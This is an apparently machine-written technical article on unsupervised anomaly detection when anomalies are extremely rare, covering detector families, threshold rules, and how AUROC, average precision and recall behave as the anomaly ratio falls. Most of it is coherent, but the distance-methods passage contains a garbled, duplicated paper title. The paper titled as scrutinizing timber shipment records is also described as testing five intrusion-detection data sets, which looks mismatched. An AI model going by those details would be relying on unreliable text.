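# Unsupervised anomaly detection when anomalies are extremely rare: how detectors fail and how benchmark scores hide it

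## Anomaly detectors, anomaly ratios and the scores used to judge them

Anomaly detection is the search for items in a data set that do not fit with the rest, such as a payment made with a stolen card, an intruder's traffic on a company network, a cracked part on a production line or a cancer cell in healthy tissue. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, trace the first formal definitions to the nineteenth century and define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Most methods are unsupervised, meaning that they work without labels showing which items are anomalies, usually because nobody knows. Labelled examples are scarce, and those that exist describe past frauds or machine failures, which new ones may not resemble. An unsupervised detector therefore models what most of the data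 looks like and measures how badly each item fits that model.

The anomaly ratio is the share of items in a data set that are anomalies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015) puts the ratio between 1% and 10% in most published experiments, and at around one in 100,000 or one in a million in many security applications. A detector that does well when one item in 20 is an anomaly may find no anomalies when only one in 100,000 is, and the usual summary scores can stay high even then.

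### From a score to a decision

In the simplest case, a detector's input is a table. Each row is an item (a payment, a patient, a photograph reduced to numbers) and each column is a feature of it. Some rows are anomalies, but no column marks them. The detector gives each row an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual items. Emmott and colleagues point out that, without labels, a user can define the task only by choosing the columns. For example, a fraud detector that is given the time of day may assign high scores to night-shift nurses' grocery purchases at 4 a.m.

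Those nurses are a problem for the whole approach. An unsupervised detector finds statistical oddities, and the user hopes these are the items worth finding. Emmott and colleagues call this the "outliers-as-targets" assumption. It fails when a careful thief makes ordinary-looking payments, or when an honest person does something strange.

Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF* (2000), argued for giving every item a degree of outlierness, whereas earlier work had mostly sorted items into outliers and the rest. But a bank has to block a payment or let it through, so someone must pick a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an item. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms. Another common rule is to flag the k highest-scoring items, where the user chooses k. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2022) build this rule into their definition of the task in *BOND*,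 a benchmark for graph data. Neither rule shows how many anomalies there are. A bank that flags the top 1% of a million payments flags 10,000 of them, whether the data contain 5,000 frauds or ten.

### How the main families score an item

The simplest idea is distance. *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets*, a paper from 2000, *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000)

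 ranks every point by the distance to its kth nearest neighbour and declares the top n points to be outliers. With k = 5, an item whose fifth-closest neighbour lies far away sits in an empty region and scores high.

That yardstick is the same everywhere, and it fails when some regions of the data are denser than others. Breunig and colleagues drew an example with 502 points: a loose cluster of 400, a tight cluster of 100, and two strays. One stray lies just outside the tight cluster, closer to it than the members of the loose cluster lie to one another, so no distance cut-off can flag the stray without flagging much of the loose cluster too. Their local outlier factor (LOF) compares an item with its own surroundings instead. It averages the item's distances to its k nearest neighbours (where a neighbour's own kth-neighbour distance is larger than the actual distance, LOF uses the larger figure,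 which smooths out chance variation). The inverse of that average is the item's local density. Then:

LOF(p) = the average, over the k nearest neighbours o of p, of density(o) / density(p)

The score is the density around an item's neighbours divided by the density around the item itself. Deep inside a cluster, whether tight or loose, it is about 1. An item whose neighbours sit in regions five times as dense as its own scores 5. Some related methods estimate a probability density over the whole space and give high scores to improbable items. Others, such as the one-class support vector machine, draw a boundary around most of the data and score an item by how far outside it falls.

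Isolation Forest separates points with random cuts instead of measuring distances. *RIFT* (2026) describes how the method builds each tree. The method draws a random subsample, picks a feature at random, picks a random value between the feature's smallest and largest values, and splits the points there. It repeats this on each part until every point is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. A point far from the rest tends to end up alone after a few cuts, while one in a crowd needs many. The method averages the number of cuts over many trees and converts it to a score, 2^(−average cuts / c), where c is the typical number for a subsample of that size. A point that takes the typical number of cuts scores 0.5, and one that separates almost at once scores close to 1.

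Reconstruction methods compress each item, rebuild it, and use the size of the difference between the original and the rebuilt version as the anomaly score. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which the data vary most and keeps only an item's position along those. If height and weight rise together in the data, a very tall and very light person is rebuilt with quite different values and so gets a high score. An autoencoder uses a neural network instead. One half compresses the item into a few numbers, the other half rebuilds it, and training reduces the error across the whole data set. Ruff and colleagues warn that a trained model may also rebuild some anomalies well, which gives them low scores.

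In a graph, items such as accounts are nodes, and the connections between them, such as payments, are edges. A node can have odd attributes, odd connections, or attributes that do not suit its connections. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks via Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, describe DOMINANT, a widely used graph autoencoder, as reconstructing a node's attributes and edges and scoring the node by a weighted sum of the two errors. Their own method, CoLA, uses contrastive learning instead of reconstruction. It trains a network to tell true pairs (a node and a sample of its own neighbourhood) from false ones (a node and a sample of another node's neighbourhood), and then samples repeatedly around each node. A node scores high if the network repeatedly fails to match it to its own neighbours.

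### Clean data, contaminated data and two different ratios

Fitting a detector means adjusting its model to a data set, the training data. A factory can photograph a thousand parts that an inspector has passed and fit a detector on those alone, in which case the training data are clean. A bank usually has to fit on whatever payments it has, undetected fraud included. That presence of unlabelled anomalies is contamination. Ruff and colleagues write it as a mixture:

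training data = (1 − η) × normal items + η × anomalies

Here η is the training anomaly ratio. As it increases, the learned boundary shifts further to include the anomalies. They think practitioners rarely have data they can be confident is clean. In *ADBench*, a benchmark of 30 detectors on 57 data sets, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) likewise note that anomaly detection, unlike some neighbouring fields, usually does not assume that the training set is free of anomalies.

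The test data have their own anomaly ratio, separate from that of the training data. The training ratio can change the scores because it can change the model. Once the model is fixed, the test ratio cannot change any item's score, but it does change the mix of items in the test and therefore some of the metrics. An experimenter can set the two ratios independently, for example by fitting on defect-free parts only and testing on a batch that is half defective. In the set-up that Emmott and colleagues study, the detector fits and scores the same points, so the two ratios are equal. Removing anomalies changes both at once, and a drop in performance could come from either change.

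### One list of ten items

Suppose a detector scores ten card payments, two of them fraudulent. The table lists the payments from highest score to lowest. In each row, the last three columns show the results of setting the threshold just below that row's score, so that the detector flags that payment and every payment above it.

| Rank | Score | True status | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
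|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | normal | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.90 | anomaly | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.80 | normal | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.70 | normal | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 0.60 | anomaly | 100% | 40% | 37.5% |
| 6 | 0.50 | normal | 100% | 33% | 50% |
| 7 | 0.40 | normal | 100% | 29% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 0.30 | normal | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| 9 | 0.20 | normal | 100% | 22% | 87.5% |
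| 10 | 0.10 | normal | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Recall is the share of true anomalies that the detector flags. With a threshold of 0.65, it flags four payments, including one of the two fraudulent ones, so recall is 50%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true anomalies, here 1 out of 4, or 25%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal items that the detector flags, here 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. Accuracy, the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly, is of little use here, as Emmott and colleagues observe. A program that flags nothing is 80% accurate on this list, and 99.9% accurate when one item in a thousand is an anomaly.

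Other metrics summarise the ranking and need no threshold. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal item. The two frauds and eight normal payments in the list form 16 pairs of one fraud and one normal payment. The fraud at 0.90 outscores seven of the normal payments and the fraud at 0.60 outscores five, so AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5.

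Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each rank where an anomaly appears. If a list of ten items has two anomalies, at ranks 2 and 5, those values are 1/2 and 2/5, and the average precision is 0.45. On a long list, random scores give an average precision about equal to the anomaly ratio, but on a short list they tend to give a higher one. Random orderings of these ten items average about 0.37, so 0.45 is not far above chance. Recall at k is the share of all true anomalies that appear among the k highest-scoring items. In this example it is zero for k = 1, 50% for k = 2 and 100% for k = 5.

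If the threshold is raised to 0.92, the detector flags only one payment, which is normal, so recall is zero. AUROC is still 0.75. A detector can therefore have zero recall and a respectable AUROC at the same time, and a recall figure means little without the threshold or k used to compute it.

### Clustered and scattered anomalies

An anomaly ratio doesn't show whether the anomalies are clustered (close together) or scattered (far from one another). A gang's 300 nearly identical fraudulent payments form a cluster, whereas 300 unrelated typing errors, each at a different firm, will mostly be scattered. Several of the detectors above treat close neighbours as a sign of normality, so with k = 5, each of the gang's payments gets a low anomaly score because it has 299 close neighbours.

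This is usually called masking, when the anomalies are so numerous and so close together that they look like a normal group. *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (2025) discusses it alongside swamping, in which a detector wrongly identifies normal points as anomalies, and says that Isolation Forest's subsampling eases both. A small subsample may contain only one or two of the gang's payments, which are then easy to isolate.

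Emmott and colleagues measure how clustered anomalies are by the logarithm of the ratio of the normal items' variance to the anomalies' variance. A value above zero means the anomalies are more tightly packed than the normal items. The measure is rough, because two tight groups of anomalies at opposite ends of the data would have a large combined variance and count as scattered.

Whether anomalies count as close together also depends on the space in which distance is measured. In BOND, Liu and colleagues use "structural outliers" for densely connected nodes, such as a ring of colluding accounts, which form a cluster in the graph even if their attributes have nothing in common. In the CoLA paper, Liu and colleagues use nearly the same term differently, for a node with normal attributes but a few links to nodes it would not be expected to connect to. Clustered anomalies might be adjoining pixels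 of one scratch in an image, or a run of bad readings in a time series.

### Three explanations for low recall

*GAD in the Wild* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine graph detectors at reduced anomaly ratios. One of its graphs contains 47,712 Twitter users, 6.66% of whom are labelled as spreaders of misinformation. At that ratio, GCNAE, a plain graph autoencoder, had a recall of about 29% and an AUROC of 0.91. In a version of the graph with a ratio of 0.1%, its recall was zero, but its AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.94. There are at least three possible explanations for a result like this, and they require different remedies.

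Unusual but normal items may outnumber the anomalies. At an AUROC of 0.94, about 6% of normal users, some 3,000 people, score above an anomaly on average, and the reduced graph contains fewer than fifty anomalies. If the detector flags only a short list, normal users can fill it even if the detector has not become worse at ranking. A longer list would recover the anomalies but add many false alarms. Better features might move the anomalies up the ranking.

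Zhou and colleagues favour absorption, in which the detector treats anomalies as part of the normal data because its fitted model covers them. Masking is the special case in which this happens because the anomalies are numerous and close together. Absorption lowers the anomalies' own scores, so it should normally lower AUROC, but AUROC rose for this detector on this graph. It is also strange to attribute absorption to rarity, because a handful of anomalies has little effect on the fitted model. Emmott and colleagues suggested that very rare anomalies may suit methods that treat all the training data as normal, which is consistent with this. If absorption does get worse as anomalies become rarer, the mechanism still needs an explanation.

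The test may also be at fault. To reduce the number of anomalies, Zhou and colleagues relabelled most of them as normal and replaced their attributes with an average taken from normal nodes, but left their edges in place. Roughly 3,100 users marked as anomalies in the original data therefore count as normal while keeping their old connections, and a detector that still gives them high scores is penalized. Wrong labels and a threshold chosen for a higher anomaly ratio can also distort results, as can having very few anomalies. With 47 anomalies, one more hit changes recall by about two percentage points. In the Enron e-mail graph that Liu and colleagues include in BOND, which has five outliers among 13,533 nodes, one more hit changes it by twenty.

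## Theory: what rarity alone does to each score

The first explanation for low recall is that unusual but normal items outnumber the anomalies. We can calculate how this affects each metric by keeping a fitted detector and its score distributions for anomalies and normal items fixed, and changing only the test anomaly ratio. Some metrics stay the same and others fall by a factor of a hundred, even though the detector is no worse.

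### Precision from three numbers

Let r be the anomaly ratio of the test data, R the recall at some threshold and F the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Out of n items, the detector flags rRn anomalies and (1 − r)Fn normal items. The n cancels, which leaves:

precision = rR / (rR + (1 − r)F)

Recall concerns only the anomalies and the false-positive rate only the normal items, so at a given threshold neither depends on the mix. Precision does, and the dependence is easier to see as odds:

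true alarms / false alarms = r/(1 − r) × R/F

R/F depends on the detector and its threshold, and r/(1 − r) depends on the data. When half the items are anomalies, a detector that flags 37% of anomalies and 1% of normal items raises 37 true alarms for every false one. When 0.1% are anomalies, the same detector raises 27 false alarms for every true one. The false-alarm problem in intrusion detection follows from this arithmetic.

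Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, considered a weaker detector, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Its precision fell from 0.889 when half the items were anomalies to 0.008 when 0.1% were. Its accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90, because it misclassifies 10% of normal items but 20% of anomalies, and the share of normal items grew. A much lower false-positive rate delays the fall in precision but does not prevent it. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) plots precision against the share of anomalies for a hypothetical classifier with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. By the formula, its precision is 38% when 0.1% of items are anomalies and 6% when 0.01% are.

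Making anomalies rarer does not change AUROC. If nine in ten anomalies are discarded at random, there are fewer pairs of an anomaly and a normal item to compare, but the anomaly is just as likely to score higher in each pair. Average precision falls because precision drops at every remaining anomaly's rank. On a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, each point moves straight down because recall at that threshold stays the same.

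Baygin and colleagues checked this with 100 anomaly scores and 100 normal scores, then repeated every normal score 99 times so that anomalies made up 1% of the set. AUROC was 0.866 in both sets, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. Random scores would have an expected average precision of 0.512 in the first set and 0.011 in the second, so average precision at 1% was still about thirty times the chance level.

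AUROC stays constant only on average, however. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) gave items random scores 100 times at each ratio. At the extreme ratios, the typical run that beat chance reached an AUROC of about 0.75. A test set with a single anomaly would produce the same figure, because random scoring is then equally likely to give any AUROC between 0 and 1. The noise comes from the small number of anomalies, so it is negligible at a ratio of 0.1% if the test set has ten million items, 10,000 of them anomalies.

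Average precision rises as anomalies become more common, even if the detector ranks them no better, so the rise can be mistaken for a finding about the detector. Datta, Muthiah and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing Shipment Records To Thwart Illegal Timber Trade*, varied the anomaly ratio of their test data from 2% to 10% on five intrusion-detection data sets. Their detector's average precision was higher at 10% than at 2% on all five, rising from 0.65 to 0.75 on NSL-KDD, for example. They concluded that rarer anomalies are harder to detect, but they did not report AUROC, which could have shown whether the detector ranked anomalies less well when they were rarer.

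### One detector, three ratios, five threshold rules

Suppose normal items' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalies' scores follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2. The difference between a random anomaly's score and a random normal item's score then has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the anomaly scores higher with probability 0.92. This probability is the AUROC, and it stays the same however rare anomalies are. Average precision falls from 0.59 when anomalies make up 6.66% of items (the share of misinformation spreaders in the Twitter graph) to 0.062 at 0.1% and 0.009 at 0.01%.

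Recall depends on the threshold. The table gives recall, then precision, for five ways of choosing the threshold, assuming the test set is large enough that chance variation is negligible.

| Threshold rule | Ratio 6.66% | Ratio 0.1% | Ratio 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 1% of normal items (scores above 2.33) | 37%, 73% | 37%, 3.6% | 37%, 0.4% |
| Flag as many items as there are anomalies | 56%, 56% | 13%, 13% | 4%, 4% |
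| Flag the top 6.66% of items | 56%, 56% | 69%, 1.0% | 69%, 0.1% |
| Flag as many as possible with at least half of them anomalies | 62%, 50% | 1.5%, 50% | 0.03%, 50% |
| Make the fewest errors in total | 37%, 72% | 0.7%, 63% | 0.02%, 60% |

As anomalies get rarer, recall stays level under the first rule, falls under the second, rises under the third and falls almost to zero under the last two. The detector is the same in every cell. A collapse in recall on rare anomalies therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the threshold rule, and even then the detector itself may not have changed. This includes the zero recall in Zhou and colleagues' graph benchmark.

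The second rule sets k equal to the number of anomalies, which makes recall and precision identical. Published tests often use it. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for example, flags the top 0.17% of scores in a credit-card data set where 0.17% of the payments are fraudulent. The rule is not neutral, because it adapts to rarer anomalies by raising the threshold. In the two-curve example, the threshold climbs from 1.86 to 3.13 to 3.73, while the anomalies stay centred on 2. In a million items with 1,000 anomalies, the 1,000 highest scores belong to 129 anomalies and 871 normal items.

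A real user seldom knows the number of anomalies. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) notes that some unsupervised methods therefore ask the user for the expected contamination, the share of items that are anomalies. If the user's figure is right, the detector flags about as many items as there are anomalies, as in the second rule. If the user copies 6.66% from a benchmark and the real ratio is 0.1%, the detector follows the third rule. Recall rises to 69%, but only 689 of the 66,600 flagged items are anomalies.

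The fourth rule limits the share of false alarms among the flagged items. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) bases its main metric on recall under such a limit rather than on AUROC, because even a small false-positive rate can mean many false alarms when normal items are in a large majority. By the odds formula, for half the alarms to be real at an anomaly ratio of 0.1%, the detector must be 999 times as likely to flag an anomaly as a normal item. In the example, this requires a threshold of about 4.18, which only 1.5% of anomalies reach.

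Minimising total errors means flagging an item only when it is more likely to be an anomaly than not. For these two curves, that happens when the score exceeds

1 + ½ ln((1 − r)/r)

which is 2.32 at a ratio of 6.66% and 4.45 at 0.1%. Each further tenfold drop in the ratio adds about 1.15. In a million items with 1,000 anomalies, this threshold finds seven anomalies and raises four false alarms. It makes 997 errors, against 1,000 for a program that flags nothing. The rule is optimal in its own terms, and useless to anyone who minds missing a fraud more than checking an honest payment.

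The best threshold depends heavily on how missed positives and false alarms are weighted. Baygin and colleagues compared five thresholds on one set of scores at a ratio of 10%, counting each missed positive as twenty false alarms. Recall ranged from 78% to 95% and precision from 70% down to 35%. The threshold chosen to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, had the best F1 on the test data but also the highest weighted error. They chose their thresholds on a separate labelled set, which users of unsupervised detectors usually don't have.

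### The dispute over AUROC and average precision

When one summary score stays at 0.92 and another drops from 0.59 to 0.009, a researcher has to decide which to report. Many papers on rare events present average precision, the usual way of computing the area under the precision-recall curve, as the settled choice.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made that case in an influential paper, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At the threshold where it found 500 of the positives, it raised 160 false alarms with the smaller set of negatives and 1,600 with the larger. Precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, but the ROC curve was identical. They thought readers of the ROC curve would overrate the classifier. They also searched for genome-wide studies that had used one common type of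 classifier on imbalanced data. Of the 33 they found, 22 used ROC curves and four used precision-recall curves.

They also re-tested programs that search genomes for microRNA genes. On a set in which 7% of the sequences were real genes, a program called MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.992 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.945. On a second set, from a worm genome, where 0.8% were real, the figures were 0.772 and 0.106. Rarity alone doesn't change AUROC, so it can't explain the whole drop. The second set also had harder negatives, which were candidates picked out by another program rather than shuffled sequences as in the first set. The comparison within the second set is stronger evidence. RNAmicro had the best AUROC there, 0.886, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.054, about half of MiRFinder's.

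McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the idea that rarity should decide between the metrics. They put the two in the same form. For each anomaly, set the threshold at its score and note the false-positive rate F and the share S of all items that lie above it. Then:

AUROC = 1 − the mean of F

average precision = 1 − (1 − r) × the mean of F/S

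Near the top of the list S is small, so dividing by it makes mistakes there count for more. In the earlier table of ten payments, the frauds are at ranks 2 and 5, each directly below a normal payment. Swapping either fraud with the payment above it raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. Average precision rises from 0.45 to 0.70 if the first fraud is swapped, but only to 0.50 if the second is.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for cancer screening, where a missed case is worse than a false alarm and thresholds are low. They recommend average precision where false positives are expensive, as when a laboratory can afford to test only the most promising molecules.

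Their other objection is that tuning by average precision can be unfair to groups with fewer positives. They simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of people were positives and repeatedly chose whichever small change most improved the overall score. Choosing by average precision mainly helped the 5% group, and in one version of the experiment the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Choosing by AUROC helped both groups. A bank that tuned a fraud detector by average precision might likewise improve detection in countries where fraud is common at the expense of countries where it is rare.

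McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that average precision is better for imbalanced data. They found it in 424 papers. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The usual citation was a 2006 paper in which Davis and Goadrich discuss the curves but never say that the area under one is a better metric than the area under the other.

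Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, respond directly to Saito and Rehmsmeier. They simulated three classifiers of different quality at class ratios of 50%, 10% and 1%. Each classifier's typical AUROC was the same at all three ratios, so they argue that rarity does not inflate AUROC, and that it seems inflated only if average precision is assumed to be the correct measure.

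They also could not find a simple correction that makes average precision comparable between data sets. They tried subtracting the score expected by chance, dividing by it, and rescaling between the chance score and a perfect score, but the result still changed with the ratio. In the two-curve example, the detector stays the same as anomalies become rarer, yet average precision minus chance falls from 0.52 to 0.061 to 0.009, while average precision divided by chance rises from 9 to 62 to 90.

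All this holds only if the added normal items are as hard as the old ones, as Richardson and colleagues state. When they added only negatives that scored below all the positives, AUROC rose and average precision did not change. In the two-curve example, doubling the number of normal items by adding records that no detector would confuse with an anomaly raises AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96 but leaves the top of the list unchanged.

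The replies are therefore right about the arithmetic, and AUROC remains valid when anomalies are rare. But Saito and Rehmsmeier's second argument, which does involve rarity, still holds. They constructed two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.80, one good at the top of its ranking and the other good lower down. Suppose we check as many top-ranked items as there are anomalies. With equal numbers of anomalies and normal items, both classifiers find 72% of the anomalies. At a ratio of 0.1%, the first finds 17% and the second 0.4%. As anomalies become rarer, anyone who can check only a short list has to rely more on the very top of the ranking, and AUROC gives that region almost no weight. McDermott and colleagues would presumably reply that the reason to prefer average precision here is the short list, not the rarity. That's fair, but in anomaly detection the two usually occur together.

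Papers since then still differ on which score to use. *VAE-Inf* repeats the 2015 argument that AUROC can mislead under severe imbalance. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, uses AUROC as its main metric because the class ratio does not affect it, and the area under the precision-recall curve as a secondary one. Hermary and colleagues favor neither score and ask readers to interpret each in light of the class ratio. Their example is MVTec AD, a collection of factory photographs. About 73% of its test images show a defect, but only 3.3% of the pixels are defective, so random scores give an average precision of about 0.73 for whole images and 0.03 for pixels.

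### Partial AUROC and precision at a reference ratio

Two compromises try to keep AUROC's independence of the ratio while paying attention to false alarms.

Partial AUROC measures the area under the ROC curve only up to a chosen false-positive rate. Richardson and colleagues use a limit of 10% and rescale the result so that random scores get 0.5 and perfect ones get 1. Of the two classifiers with equal AUROC, the one that ranks better at the top of the list gets 0.71 and the other gets 0.57, whatever the class ratio. They also compared two methods of predicting which parts of an antibody bind to its target, which differed by 0.02 in full AUROC and by 0.07 in partial AUROC.

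A 10% limit on the false-positive rate is far too loose for very rare anomalies. Richardson and colleagues suggest this limit for choosing a model, using the example of a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies. If nearly all the candidates are negatives, the limit allows about 10,000 false positives, a hundred times as many antibodies as the researcher can test. In the two-curve example, flagging as many items as there are anomalies corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.09% at a ratio of 0.1%, and of 0.01% at a ratio of 0.01%. A limit that matches the list someone will actually read has to shrink with the ratio, so partial AUROC is independent of the ratio only if the limit is chosen without considering it.

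The alternative is to keep precision and recalculate it. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, pick a reference ratio r₀ and reweight the false positives as if the test data had that ratio:

precision at r₀ = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = r(1 − r₀) / (r₀(1 − r))

TP and FP are the numbers of flagged anomalies and flagged normal items. In a million items with an anomaly ratio of 6.66%, the threshold of 2.33 flags about 24,800 anomalies and 9,300 normal items. For a reference ratio of 0.1%, w is about 71, and precision falls from 73% to 3.6%, the same as in the table. Doing this at every threshold gives a recalculated average precision. Siblini and colleagues tested the method on card-fraud data with a ratio of 0.17%. Its results nearly matched those of a more laborious method, which discards random items to reach the right ratio and repeats this many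 times.

The recalculation matters most when anomalies are more common in the test data than in real life. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes how researchers create this mismatch by keeping every example of the rare class and discarding some of the common one, which makes the precision they report too optimistic. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) recommends drawing the ROC curve together with a curve of recall against 1 − precision, computed for the class ratio expected in the target population. The same correction works for F1, as in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models.

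The reference ratio should be close to the one expected in use. Siblini and colleagues compared how different metrics ranked 30 models on each of more than 600 data sets. Most of the data sets were fairly balanced, and on those the rankings were largely similar. On the four with ratios below 1%, different metrics often ranked different models first. Average precision recalculated to a ratio of one half ranked the models more like AUROC than like ordinary average precision, so using one half as the reference loses the emphasis on false alarms that is the reason to use precision.

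Recalculation also relies on the false-positive rate measured in the test, which is hard to measure at the high thresholds used when anomalies are rare. In the two-curve example, at a ratio of 0.01% with k set to the number of anomalies, about one normal item in 10,000 scores above the threshold. A test set with 1,000 normal items would most likely contain no such items, and the formula would then give a precision of 100% at any reference ratio, when the true figure is 4%.

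## How a detector comes to treat anomalies as normal

So far, only the test data have changed, not the fitted detector. But most detectors train on data that already contain anomalies, which can shift the model so that it treats them as normal. Whether this effect grows or shrinks as anomalies become rarer depends on how the detector works.

As the training anomaly ratio η falls to zero, the training data become clean, so the fitted model should approach the one that clean data would give. Anomalies should therefore harm the fit less as they become rarer. But if a detector misses an anomaly even after fitting on clean data, lowering η will not help it detect that anomaly.

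### Principal components

Suppose principal component analysis keeps every direction with a variance above 1 and drops the rest. Suppose also that the anomalies sit close together at a distance D from the normal items, along a direction in which normal items hardly vary. In that direction, a share η of the items has the value D and the rest have values near 0, so the anomalies add a variance of

η(1 − η)D²

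With D = 6 and η = 5%, the added variance is 1.7, so the analysis keeps the direction, reconstructs the anomalies almost perfectly and gives them scores near zero. At η = 0.1%, the added variance is 0.04, so the analysis drops the direction and each anomaly has a squared error of about 36. The analysis starts keeping the direction when η reaches about 2.9%.

Even very rare anomalies can capture a component if they are far enough away. At 0.1% they need to be about 32 units away, and at 0.01% about 100 units, which a misplaced decimal point can easily cause. Anomalies are harder to absorb when they are scattered. If the 5% spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions, they add only 0.18 to the variance in each, and the analysis keeps none of those directions.

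### Densities and boundaries

A density model fitted on a mixture of normal items and anomalies finds some density wherever anomalies gather.

Suppose items have two features, and the normal items and the anomalies form two round, bell-shaped clouds far apart. Suppose also that the model has enough data to learn the mixture exactly. The table gives AUROC, then recall when the detector flags as many items as there are anomalies.

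| Anomaly cloud | η = 5% | η = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| As wide as the normal cloud | 0.97, 50% | 0.9995, 50% |
| A tenth as wide | 0.10, 1% | 0.95, 1% |

After fitting on clean data, the same model would find practically all the anomalies in every cell.

When the normal and anomaly clouds are equally wide and anomalies make up 5% of the data (η = 5%), the middle of the anomaly cloud is one-nineteenth as dense as the middle of the normal cloud. About 5% of normal items lie in even less dense regions, so they get higher anomaly scores than an anomaly at the middle of its cloud. When η is 0.1%, only about 0.1% of normal items do, so AUROC recovers. But the number of these normal items falls only in proportion to the number of anomalies, so the share of anomalies among the top-ranked items does not improve. If the anomaly cloud is a tenth as wide, the same number of anomalies makes it 100 times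 as dense. When η is 5%, these anomalies look more normal to the detector than most normal items do. When η is 0.1%, the detector still misses nearly all of them, despite an AUROC of 0.95.

Real models fit the data less exactly than the one in this example. They either blur a small, tight cluster of anomalies or are too rigid to fit it at all, and both make the anomalies stand out more. Still, the example shows that absorption can decrease by one measure while persisting by another.

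A one-class support vector machine lets the user cap the share of training items that fall outside its boundary. If the cap is 1% and 5% of the training items are anomalies, at least four-fifths of the anomalies must fall inside. If only 0.1% are anomalies, all of them could fall outside, although normal items outside the boundary also count towards the cap.

### Neighbours and random cuts

With a nearest-neighbour detector, anomalies in a tight group mask one another only if the group has more than k members. Suppose k = 20, so that an item's score is its distance to its 20th nearest neighbour. If the group has more than 20 anomalies, each one's 20th neighbour is another anomaly close by, and its score is low. If the group has 20 or fewer, the 20th neighbour is a distant normal item, and the score is high. In a data set of 10,000 items whose anomalies form one tight group, a ratio of 5%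 means 500 anomalies, which mask one another, while a ratio of 0.05% means five, which all get high scores.

Masking here depends on the number of anomalies, not their ratio. In a million items, 0.05% is 500 anomalies, and with k = 20 the detector misses them. A detector that avoids masking on a small sample can therefore suffer from it on the full data, even if the ratio is the same. LOF has the same limit, because an anomaly surrounded by more than k others is about as densely packed as its neighbours and so scores about 1, like a normal item.

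Isolation Forest does respond to the anomaly ratio η, because each tree trains on a subsample of fixed size. A subsample of 256 items, a common default, contains about 13 anomalies on average when η is 5%. When η is 0.05%, 88% of the subsamples contain none, whether the full data set has ten thousand items or a million.

### Autoencoders and memorising

Training an autoencoder reduces its total error over all items, so early progress comes mainly from patterns that many items share. In *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, Kim and Kim (2026) prove that, during part of the training of a simple autoencoder with one hidden layer, every sufficiently distant outlier has a larger error than every normal item. Their theory predicts that this period lasts longer when outliers are rarer and when the normal items form tight clusters of similar size.

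They checked this on 2,000 simulated points in three clusters, with outliers scattered far from the cluster centres. AUROC stayed at 0.9 or above for 391 epochs (passes through the training data) with 3% outliers, but for only 94 with 25%. The best AUROC during training was 0.968 at 3% and 0.929 at 25%, a difference that the theory does not explain. Absorption therefore weakened as outliers became rarer, at least down to 3%, the lowest ratio they tried.

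But the window closed after between 433 and 509 of the 1,000 epochs in three runs with 5% outliers and different starting weights. A user without labels cannot compute AUROC to see when to stop training. The window also shrank from 596 epochs to 462 when the largest normal cluster was 27 times the size of the smallest. Kim and Kim suggest that a model may treat small normal clusters as outliers, which would add to the unusual normal items that could be confused with real anomalies.

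Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, use the early epochs to clean the data. They record how closely each item resembles its rebuilt version as training proceeds, then delete items whose records are unlike most others before fitting the final detector. This improved F1 by an average of 11.2% across eight detectors and ten data sets. They acknowledge that the cleaning may also delete rare but legitimate items. That risk matters more when anomalies are very rare, because most items that look odd are then normal, and a detector that never sees such items in training will probably flag them later.

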